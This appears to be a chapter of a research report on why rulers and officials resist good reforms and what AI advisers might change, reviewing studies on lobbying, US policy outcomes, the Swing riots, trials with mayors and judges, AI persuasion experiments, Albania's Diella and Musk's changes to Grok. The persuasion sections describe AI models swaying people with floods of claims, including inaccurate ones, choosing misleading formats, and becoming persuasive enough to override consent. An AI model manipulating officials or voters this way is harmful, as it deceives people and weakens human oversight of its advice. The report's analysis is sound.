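In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2006) tracked 20 technologies, from cotton spindles to mobile phones, across 23 industrial countries between 1788 and 2001. They asked whether producers of an old technology delay its replacement by paying politicians to regulate the new one. Nobody has records of such payments over two centuries, so they inferred lobbying from its effects.

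The simplest approach would be to check whether technology spreads more slowly in countries where politicians are easy to bribe. It probably does, but those countries also tend to be poorer and have worse schools, which would slow its spread even without lobbies.

Comin and Hobijn separated lobbying from other causes of delay, such as poverty, by comparing technologies that had a close predecessor with technologies that did not. The telegraph cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so no ordinary regulation could have saved the couriers. A steamship in 1893 was only about 20% faster than the best sailing ship, so a moderate tax or a restrictive licence might have kept sailing ships in business. Lobbying is therefore worth paying for only when the new technology has a close predecessor. If a dictatorship adopted telegraphs ten years later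 than a democracy did, and steamships 25 years later, poverty could explain ten years of delay in both cases. Comin and Hobijn would attribute the other 15 years of the steamship delay to lobbying.

Comin and Hobijn illustrate the method with railways. By the end of the nineteenth century China had 829 km of track, while Portugal, with about a hundredth of the area and an equally undemocratic government, had almost three times as much. In China, coal and the rice collected as tax travelled by water, and the junk owners and officials who profited from this traffic obstructed the railways. Permits were hard to get, and opponents blew up bridges. Comin and Hobijn attribute Portugal's faster progress to its lack of navigable rivers, which meant that it had no canal lobby. Belgium, which had canals but a more democratic government, built railways quickly. Two facts weaken the example. Boats had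 carried wine down Portugal's Douro for centuries, and Chinese officials also feared that railways would help foreign armies.

China is not among the 23 countries, so the main results do not depend on it. Comin and Hobijn measured how democratic each government was, whether the military ran it, how well the courts worked, and how freely the legislature could act. All four features mattered more for technologies with a close predecessor. Together these extra effects account for about half of the variation in how far such technologies had spread, after allowing for each technology's usual spread at each date. Comin and Hobijn (2009) reported the same main result in the published article.

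Legislatures with more power to tax and to override vetoes slowed these technologies down more. Lobbies have more reason to spend money on a legislature that can oppose a president. An independent legislature might therefore keep a ruler from blocking an AI's reform but still give an industry a way to block it.

The main weakness is that Comin and Hobijn never observe any lobbying, and sometimes no lobby was necessary. In 1930, for example, Japan's Ministry of Railways was itself preparing a bill to take over the bus and lorry services that competed with its trains. Some of the estimates are also fragile. The effect of the courts disappears when Comin and Hobijn allow income, schooling and electricity to matter more for one kind of technology than for the other. When they use only changes within countries over time, the effects of democracy and military rule fall by about half and are no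 longer statistically significant in one of their two ways of sorting the technologies. The effect of a powerful legislature remains in both tests.

All 20 technologies eventually spread, so the evidence is about adoption being delayed rather than permanently blocked. It still qualifies Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that economic losers seldom stop a major change, because a twenty-year delay can matter a great deal to the people who live through it.

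### Who gets their way in Washington

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, the political scientists Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes in US federal policy that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated what share of people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, whom they call affluent, supported each change, and recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed it.

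With the other groups' views held constant, a proposal had roughly a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens wanted it. Support among the affluent mattered much more, and the chance rose from 18% when one in five of them favoured a proposal to 45% when four in five did. Strong opposition from five interest groups, with none in favour, reduced the chance to 16%.

In these figures, change is also much easier to prevent than to bring about. Proposals that 80% of the public supported became policy only 43% of the time. Even when the affluent and the interest groups both strongly favoured a change, it happened only 56% of the time. Of the 1,357 proposals on which at least one interest group took a side, the groups mostly opposed the change in 55% of cases and mostly favoured it in 36%. The proposals that the affluent and the interest groups both opposed were the least likely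 to pass, and most of them were tax increases, which is discouraging for a land tax.

Elite resistance is only part of the explanation. American law-making requires agreement between a president and two chambers of Congress, so a proposal can fail even when nobody powerful opposes it. The three sets of preferences together also explain only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

The affluent in this study are households at the 90th percentile of income, which earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars and are hardly an elite. Gilens and Page use their views as a stand-in for those of the truly wealthy, which they expect to be further from the average citizen's in the same direction.

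Critics have focused on how often affluent and middle-income Americans want the same thing. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data to count which group won when they disagreed. According to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on only 185 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and the middle-income group on 47%. If a fair coin had decided each proposal, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly half the time.

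Gilens (2015), replying to another critic in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, distinguished getting what one wants from having influence. A peasant who happens to share the king's opinions about taxes will like the king's taxes but has no power over them. The distinction is fair, and it also weakens the count of 185, because most proposals fail and whichever group opposes change will therefore usually get what it wants, whether or not it has influence.

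Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that we cannot tell from the data who has influence. In earlier work, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns shows that this can hide the influence of the poor. Suppose that among proposals the poor favour more than the rich do, 25% pass when 60% of the poor are in favour and 35% pass when 80% are. Among proposals the rich favour more, 25% pass when 20% of the poor are in favour and 35% pass when 40% are. Within each set, greater support from the poor raises the chance of success by ten points. But someone who pools the two sets will see almost no effect, because 30% of proposals pass in each, even though average support among the poor is 70% in the first and 30% in the second.

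Enns tested this with simulated data in which rich and poor had equal influence. Gilens's method wrongly estimated that the poor had none and that the rich had about three times their true influence. Correcting the method does not reveal who has influence, because when Enns simulated a government that listened only to the rich, the corrected method made it appear to listen to the poor too.

The 2014 article used all 1,779 proposals, so it avoids that mistake, but it depends on a correction for errors shared by different income groups' answers to the same poll. The raw correlation between the views of affluent and middle-income people is 0.94, where 1 means they always move together. The correction lowers this to 0.78, which makes the two groups much easier to tell apart. Enns thinks Gilens and Page almost certainly overestimated the shared error. Treating the public as a single group, he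 finds that policy follows both public opinion and business groups, with no statistically significant difference between the two effects.

According to *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires"* (2026), Enns believes he has overturned the claim that average citizens have little or no influence. His article supports the more modest conclusion that these data cannot establish the claim. The figures on how rarely popular changes happen are unaffected, because they do not depend on separating the rich from the middle class. They are also more useful for judging whether a popular reform proposed by an AI would pass.

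### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm labourers in the early nineteenth century earned up to half their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began a wave of machine-breaking, arson and attacks on officials that spread across 45 counties. People called these the Swing riots, after an imaginary leader named Captain Swing.

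*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers to locate threshing machines, then matched them with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of parishes without one.

This could be misleading in either direction. Farmers may have bought machines in places that were already tense for some other reason, or they may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, in which case the figures would understate the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore needed a factor that influenced where the machines went but had no other connection with unrest, and they chose heavy clay soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils. Parishes with only heavy clay soil had about half as many machines, and about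 half as many riots, as parishes with none.

The method fails if clay parishes were more peaceful for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth found that clay parishes and other parishes had similar population densities, shares of farm workers and spending on the poor. The two groups also had about as much unrest as each other before 1830. This last comparison is the most important check, but it relies on only 679 recorded incidents over some seventy years, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

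In a direct comparison, each recorded machine is associated with about 0.4 extra riots, while the comparison based on soil gives more than six. The second figure seems far too high, given that the average parish had 0.3 riots, but incomplete machine records could explain it. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 11% had an advertisement for one. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, six riots per recorded machine would mean fewer than one per actual machine. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many they caused.

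Machines were not the only cause of the riots. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match. The harvest had been poor, and many villages had lost the common land where labourers once kept animals. The link between machines and riots was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of that land. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link was only a third as strong as in the other half, probably because displaced labourers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth regard these two comparisons as only suggestive because they do not use the soil method.

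The rioters were labourers and craftsmen, so the study provides evidence about groups that oppose a technology but little about rulers who refuse advice. The authorities sided with the machines' owners, as they had against the Luddites, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The riots may still have had some success. According to the summary of an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines*, technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas, but the published article omits this claim. Caprettini and Voth also credit the riots with helping to bring about a period of institutional reform, which would mean that the riots made rulers less able to resist political change.

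### From past technologies to transformative AI

Comin and Hobijn's reasoning suggests that lobbies could not hold back a technology as superior as transformative AI for long, but it applies to things that customers can choose for themselves, as merchants could choose to send telegrams even if couriers objected. An AI's proposed reforms, such as a land tax, would have to pass through the kind of institutions that Gilens and Page studied, where most changes fail. A country might therefore adopt AI within a few years and still reject most of what it recommended.

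The lobbies might also be on different sides this time. In Comin and Hobijn's model, the old producer succeeds partly because he is the only producer present when the legislature decides on barriers. AI companies, by contrast, are already large and lobby governments. They could defeat older industries that want protection, then use the same influence against reforms that threaten their own position.

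The samples may understate resistance. Comin and Hobijn chose 20 major technologies, all of which succeeded, so their data would omit any invention that lobbies suppressed completely. Gilens and Page include only ideas that a pollster thought worth asking about, which excludes anything too radical for public debate. An AI's most valuable proposals might well be that radical.

The averages also come from changes that affected one industry or region at a time. A thresher near Manchester could look for work in a mill. If AI replaced many kinds of work at once, the remote parishes would be a better guide than the average parish, and even they may understate the unrest, because a labourer there could still move to a town. Caprettini and Voth note that unrest caused by technological unemployment has so far been rare, but they attribute the severity of the Swing riots to fast, concentrated job losses.

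Every government in these studies depended on its people. If AI ends that dependence, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, more data from the same two centuries would not show how governments would then behave.

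## Experiments on persuading officials and voters

Experiments can help show whether politicians who reject a good idea have understood it. A list of which proposals became law, like the one Gilens and Page compiled, does not show this. In an experiment, a researcher can give evidence to randomly chosen officials and compare what they do with what other officials do. If officials who receive good evidence act on it, ignorance was holding the reform back, and a better adviser should help. If they accept the evidence and still do nothing, the obstacle is something other than ignorance.

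### Mayors and a reminder letter

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with a nonpartisan association of Brazilian local governments. In late 2016 the association held a convention for mayors about to take office. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A presenter described letters that remind people to pay their taxes, showed an example, and explained that such letters had improved compliance in trials elsewhere, giving a main estimate of 12%.

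About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities were sending reminders of some kind. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 20 points. But tax officials who had not attended the session estimated the letters' effects more accurately if their mayor had attended, which suggests that the information reached the people who needed it.

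In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. They could then give up lottery tickets to learn what a real study had found. On average they valued this information at about $36. Those who saw a result revised their guesses about a third of the way towards it, and further when the study was large. About a quarter did not revise their guesses at all. Hjort and colleagues found little evidence that officials favoured results that confirmed their opinions or made the programme look good.

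These mayors do not resemble rulers who refuse to learn, but reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and they bring in money the mayor can spend. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, every ruler would adopt a change that raised his revenue without endangering his position. Yet if attendance raised adoption from 32% to 42%, more than half of the municipalities whose mayors heard the evidence still sent no reminders. Fear of the voters does not explain this, since mayors who could not stand for re-election were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could.

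Hjort and colleagues also concede that a recommendation from the same trusted association might have worked equally well without the research evidence. If so, officials' trust in an AI adviser could matter more than its ability to explain its proposals.

### Cities that tested a reform and dropped it

Officials who have run a trial themselves have less reason to doubt that the results apply where they work than the Brazilian mayors, who heard about trials in other places. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that helps governments test small changes to their services. In one typical trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines received the usual letter and others a simpler one.

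The cities adopted the new version after 27% of the trials. In a policy brief on the same trials, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) compare the results with forecasts by 118 researchers and practitioners.

| Type of trial | Number of trials | Share adopted | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect or a harmful one | 16 | 25% | 11% |
| Improvement, not statistically significant | 24 | 25% | 23% |
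| Statistically significant improvement | 33 | 30% | 47% |
| Changed a letter or email the city already sent | 21 | 67% | 41% |
| Introduced a new letter or email | 52 | 12% | 30% |

Cities were far more likely to adopt a change if they already had a letter to revise, while whether the change worked made almost no difference. DellaVigna and colleagues consider several explanations for this gap. Printing costs cannot account for it, because the gap was similar for emails. The gap also appears among trials within a single city, so differences in how well cities are run cannot explain it. Staff had not forgotten what they learned either, since 14 of the 15 who said they remembered the results had them right.

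The most likely explanation is organisational inertia. When a department already sends a letter every month, somebody only has to replace the text. A new letter needs a person to write it, a budget and a place in the calendar, and once the trial ended nobody had the job of sending it again. City employees told the researchers that higher priority from their leaders would help most, ahead of money, staff or training, and they rated stronger evidence among the least useful forms of help. The cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had if they had kept every change that worked.

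These numbers provide a baseline for judging elite resistance. Cities abandoned 23 of the 33 changes that demonstrably worked, although lawyers and political leaders had already approved them and hardly anyone stood to lose. Suppose that 70% of good proposals that threaten no one fail, and 90% of proposals that threaten a ruler fail. A failure would then raise the odds that a proposal had threatened a ruler by only about 30%. If a government let an AI's plan for faster planning permits lapse, that alone would be weak evidence that a landowner had blocked it.

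### How officials weigh a result

Officials who do want to use evidence can still misread it. Statistics offers a rule for how far a new result should change an estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate), where k = V₀ / (V₀ + V₁)

V₀ measures the uncertainty of the old estimate, and V₁ that of the new result. Suppose an official expects a scheme to raise school attendance by 3 points, and a study reports 5. If the study is as uncertain as his own guess, k is one half and he should now expect 4. If the study is nine times as uncertain, k is one tenth and he should expect only 3.2.

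*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested how closely people follow this rule. The participants were officials, aid agency staff and researchers, recruited mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. They paid too little attention to a study's precision, and they changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. Together these habits could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule would justify, and to be too sure of it. Researchers did not do significantly better than officials.

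The officials started out expecting programmes to work better than the researchers expected, and they were more certain of it, although they said they knew less about them. Such certainty makes an adviser's work harder, because an official who considers his own guess nine times as precise as the study will move only from 3 to 3.2. Given that belief, he will be following the rule correctly.

The bias towards good news does not appear in Hjort and colleagues' data, so it may depend on the people or the programmes. If the bias is real, an AI that honestly reported that a minister's favourite scheme was failing would have less influence than one that praised it. Vivalt and Coville found that people followed the rule slightly more closely when they saw the number of participants in a study than when they saw a range of statistical error. An AI could choose the clearest format for each official,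 or the most misleading.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a statistical estimate of how likely certain offenders were to commit another crime. The sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail for nonviolent offenders with low scores, but judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose risk scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison or jail. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the scores did influence judges. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed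 to use the scores less over time.

Much of the disagreement concerned age. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raised a defendant's score, while judges have traditionally regarded it as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of imprisonment for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. The published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) describes the judges' departures from the recommendations as systematic and "suggestive of alternative objectives". The judges did not think it was right to imprison the teenagers most likely to reoffend, so they did not need a better forecast of which ones would.

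The algorithm was also not very accurate. When Stevenson and Doleac built their own version under ideal conditions, it explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Judges lost little by ignoring it, but they might lose a lot by ignoring a far more accurate system. But future crime may be hard to predict, in which case greater intelligence would improve the scores only slightly.

For sex offenders, the guidelines used the score only to permit longer sentences, yet sentences became shorter on average. The score may have given judges political cover. Judges told the researchers that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. A judge who is lenient with a low-scoring offender can point to the score if that person reoffends. Stevenson and Doleac call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a criminal featured in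 American political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

If the hypothesis is right, an AI's advice can change what officials do without changing what they believe, because it lowers their personal risk in acting. A health minister who knows that a small hospital is unsafe might close it if she could tell voters that the AI had recommended doing so. This would help with reforms that rulers avoid for fear of blame, but it would do little for a reform that strengthens a ruler's rivals, because he would still face stronger rivals even if everyone blamed the AI.

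### Self-interest, inertia or judgement

Inertia best explains the American cities' choices. A self-interested mayor has no reason to prefer an edited letter to a new one, and an official exercising judgement would have considered whether the letter worked. Self-interest may still have played a part higher up, because city leaders give priority to what wins them credit, and few voters reward a mayor for improving a notice about parking fines.

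In Virginia, judgement better explains why judges departed from the algorithm, because they did so in a consistent direction that they could defend openly. This does not make every departure admirable. In the courts where the scores had most influence, black defendants received harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score. If the idea of political cover is correct, career worries also mattered to some judges.

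None of these experiments required officials to give up anything they valued, so the results cannot show how often rulers block reforms that threaten them. They do show that good advice fails for other reasons, and an AI could help with some of these. For example, if a department let software send the new letters each month, nobody would need to remember to send them.

### AI against champion debaters

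Other experiments measure how well AI changes people's opinions. The most demanding is reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compares several leading AI models with skilled, highly motivated human persuaders. Across four studies, 6,923 members of the public took part in almost 19,000 conversations.

In the main studies, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Other participants chatted with an AI about a subject unrelated to politics, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

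| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Leading competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Before their second attempt, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and reading what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people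 who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

The last study tested whether people would also give money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years, and others talked to an AI. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

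Both effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about the charity were not measurably more generous with a new £1 four and a half months later. Unless the AI kept talking to people, most of the persuasion would fade before a reform could complete three readings in parliament over a year.

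### What makes a model persuasive

The AI's advantage came largely from how quickly it could produce information. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims predicted persuasion very well.

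The number of true claims predicted it less well. Participants could barely tell when a partner gave them false information, and they felt as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the humans, and others were much less accurate.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier and larger study that Hackenburg also led, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade, or instructing it to supply plenty of facts and evidence, increased persuasiveness more than using a bigger model or tailoring messages to each person. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company could therefore make an AI adviser more persuasive without improving its advice, and officials might not notice.

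In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked about 2,200 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was important because many psychologists had thought evidence could not change such believers' minds. But in 2026 Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, although researchers had once hoped that facts delivered by AI would mainly correct errors.

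Ministers might be harder to impress with many facts, since they have staff who supply them with information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was smaller among participants who already knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. The difference is modest, and even the better-informed participants knew far less than a finance minister.

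### Changing beliefs and changing interests

Participants in the AI experiments had almost nothing at stake, which may explain why AI can change a stranger's opinion in a quarter of an hour while city officials ignore a result they obtained themselves. Someone who changed his mind about rail fares did not have to act on it, and the most anyone in the charity study could lose was £1.

They had also agreed to take part and were paid for their time. Most of the mayors in Brazil who were invited to a free session on raising revenue stayed away, even though it was held at a convention they were already attending. An AI could not persuade ministers who similarly chose not to talk to it.

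Changing people's opinions also does not reliably change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which an AI's effect on people's attitudes was unrelated to its effect on whether they took political action. Conversations dense with information shift attitudes most, but they did less to get people to act.

The gap between opinion and action may be much wider for a ruler. The ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model who turns down a 10% gain to avoid a 30% risk of losing office already believes that the reform works, so further proof of its benefits would not move him. But if he has overestimated the risk and it is really only 5%, the reform would be in his interest, and an adviser who could prove this to him would win him over. Honest persuasion can therefore work only on rulers who misjudge their own interests.

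An AI might instead try to make a ruler care more about other people. Suppose a land tax would cost a minister £2 million and benefit ten million citizens by £200 each, or £2 billion in total. He should support it if he cares about citizens' money more than a thousandth as much as his own. Almost any degree of kindness would meet that threshold, yet landowners often oppose land taxes, so concern for others evidently does not grow in proportion to the number of people who benefit. The charity study suggests that AI can make people more generous for a few minutes with small sums, but nobody has shown that it can make them willing to give up an estate or a career.

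Persuading voters is less direct than persuading officials, but it affects the ruler's interests, because citizens who understand a reform can punish him for withholding it. The experiments on ordinary people are more relevant to this approach. However, the effects of persuasion fade, elites can use the same tools on the public, and Gilens and Page found that even very popular proposals often fail.

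### When persuasion undermines consent

If a superintelligence could overcome all of this and talk any minister into any reform, the minister's agreement would be little evidence that the reform was good. We normally treat a parliament's approval as some evidence that a law is good, because parliaments are more likely to approve good laws than bad ones. If a parliament passes 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by 4.5. If a persuasive AI raised those rates to 95% and 90%, approval would barely change the odds. The laws passed would still be valid, but the vote would do little to protect people from the AI's mistakes.

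Sparrow's objection to rule by a benevolent machine would then apply to an adviser as well. If nobody could refuse a system after talking to it, that system would rule in practice, even if its only formal power were to write memoranda. This would be a problem even for people who accept its use on a landowner protecting his privileges, because the same system could talk to the judges who review its proposals and to the voters who might want to reverse them.

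Present systems are far less powerful than this. More than half of the participants who initially opposed a position still did not support it after talking to an AI. Human persuasion is also flawed, since ministers already listen to lobbyists who select their facts. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with the advocacy people would otherwise hear, and an AI that told the truth more often than lobbyists do would be an improvement.

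Whether an AI is less persuasive when it is wrong probably matters most for consent. Researchers can measure this by assigning the same system to argue for sound and unsound proposals and comparing how often people accept each. On present evidence, people are poor at telling the two apart, since accuracy had little effect on persuasion. Limiting an AI adviser to short, slow messages would remove its advantage over skilled humans, but also much of the information that makes its advice useful.

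### An experiment with real stakes

An experiment on elite resistance would need people in office, a proposal that could hurt them, and a record of what they did afterwards. Brazil's mayors would again be suitable. Researchers could offer them evidence on two reforms of similar value to the public, which might be the tax reminder letter and the publication of every municipal contract with the names of the winning firm's owners. Publishing the contracts costs little but could embarrass a mayor who rewards his friends and put his re-election at risk. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, found that when Brazil's federal government published audits of municipalities it had selected by lottery, corrupt mayors became less likely to win re-election.

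Some mayors would discuss the evidence with an AI, some with a human expert, and some would receive nothing. The researchers would ask each mayor in private how well he thought the reform would work, then check public records two years later for whether he had adopted it. If ignorance is the main obstacle, the evidence should make mayors more confident in both reforms and more likely to adopt them. If inertia is the main obstacle, mayors should become more confident but few should adopt either reform, except where a municipality already publishes something similar. If self-interest is the main obstacle, mayors should become equally convinced of both reforms but adopt only the letters.

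A third proposal could help show whether mayors resist reform because they would lose income or because they would lose power. Brazilian candidates must declare their assets, so researchers could see whether mayors who own a lot of land were slower to accept a higher tax on it, and whether compensation changed their minds. They could also publish the advice in some municipalities and keep it confidential in others, to test whether publicity makes mayors less willing to refuse.

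Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose evidence raised adoption of the letters by 10 percentage points and had no effect on the publication of contracts. Researchers would need about 2,800 mayors to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every mayor took part. The mayors would be divided equally between the two reforms and between evidence and no evidence. If only 38% of those invited came, as in 2016, researchers would need nearly 20,000, but Brazil has only 5,570 municipalities. Giving each mayor both proposals would reduce the number needed, though a mayor's answer to one might affect the answer to the other. There are far too few heads of national governments for a trial of this kind.

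## AI advisers in government and owners who correct their models

Researchers can't run experiments on heads of government, but a few governments already use AI in ways that resemble a machine advising a ruler. Albania went furthest in name when it gave a chatbot the title of minister in September 2025. The chatbot Grok is relevant for a different reason, which is that its owner, Elon Musk, has publicly rejected several of its political answers and his company has then changed it.

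### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as an AI assistant on e-Albania, Albania's online services portal. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. That month Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet and take all decisions on public tenders. Dawn quoted his promise that this would make tenders "100-percent corruption-free".

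Albania had a problem with public contracts, which the European Commission regularly criticises in its reports on the country. If software really chose the winners, ministers and officials would lose a power that can bring them many votes and bribes. Rama therefore seemed to be volunteering for the kind of reform that the political replacement effect would lead a ruler to refuse.

But Rama would have kept control of the software. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reported that the decrees gave him direct responsibility for it. According to Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera 'ministra' en Albania de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the "minister" has no staff or budget of its own. Moving tenders from ministers to a system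 under the prime minister would shift power from them to him. BiEPAG (2025), a policy group that studies the Balkans, warned that the government controls the data and no independent body checks the system, so patronage could become even more effective while the process appears transparent.

There is little sign that Diella has decided any tenders. A year after Diella's appointment, Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that its staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the Spanish news agency EFE that Diella was essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

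### The opposition and the court

Opposition leader Sali Berisha asked, "Who will control Diella?" Channels TV, which quoted him, noted that he too faces accusations of corruption. Thirty-nine members of parliament from his Democratic Party went to the Constitutional Court, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any law provides for.

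The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The judges held that the decrees concerned one named prime minister and set no general rule, so the court could not review them in the abstract. They also held that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. The court did not rule on whether an AI may be a minister, and ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the decision does not confirm the appointment as constitutional.

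Even so, the court's reasons leave Diella's title with little legal meaning. *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (24 Orë, 2026) reports the court's findings that Diella is a platform without legal personality, that nobody had appointed it to the Council of Ministers, and that technology cannot create, extend or transfer a public power. *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (Radio Nacional, 2026) adds that responsibility stays with the official to whom the law gives the power. People must supervise such a system and be able to suspend it if someone may have tampered with its data. Two judges dissented because they wanted the court to decide the main question. In their view, a minister must be a human being who is politically and legally accountable for decisions.

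The lawsuit is weak evidence of whether elites resist an AI's advice, because the opposition objected to giving an AI an office. Politicians might have brought the same case either to keep tenders corrupt or to keep an accountable human in charge. The ruling still affects future advice. If only officials can decide, they can overrule an AI that is wrong, which addresses part of Sparrow's worry about domination, but they can also ignore good advice.

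### The agency that built it

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors moved against eight people, including AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, as Tirana Times reported in *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The prosecutors accuse the two officials of setting unlawful criteria so that favoured companies would win contracts, and two businessmen of intimidating competitors into dropping their appeals. Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026) reports 19 suspect purchases with a combined budget of about €59 million. One of the businessmen, Ergys Agasi, denies the charges. In September 2026 a court suspended the head of the intelligence service and imposed house arrest as part of the same case.

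No evidence has emerged that anyone misused Diella itself. But an official who can write unlawful criteria into a tender could also write them into the instructions of the software that judges tenders, where a losing bidder would find them harder to spot. Even an honest AI would help only if the people who instruct it were honest or someone independent could read the instructions.

The government replaced Karçanaj but kept praising the agency. *Rama për "Albanian Digital Solutions"* (Cuka, 2026) reported that Rama called AKSHI an extraordinary success story in May 2026, when he launched a state company to develop and maintain public systems. The cabinet had given the company starting capital of 700 million lek, roughly €7.5 million. Politiko's *Under the shadow of tender investigations, AKSHI becomes the "brain"* reported that AKSHI was also expected to become the country's coordinating authority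 for AI.

In November 2026, according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. He also said that, contrary to the original idea, anyone with concerns would be able to follow the process and check it by hand. This is far from software that takes every decision, and probably better. It partly answers the objection that people cannot check an AI's judgement, especially if bidders can see how the software scored them as well as the documents they submitted.

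### Musk's corrections to Grok

Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, answers questions on his social network, X. In June 2025 a user asked it whether the left or the right had been more violent in American politics since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. Musk called this a "major fail" and "objectively false", complained that Grok was parroting the established media, and wrote that he was working on it. A few days later he proposed using Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, removing errors, and then retraining Grok on the result.

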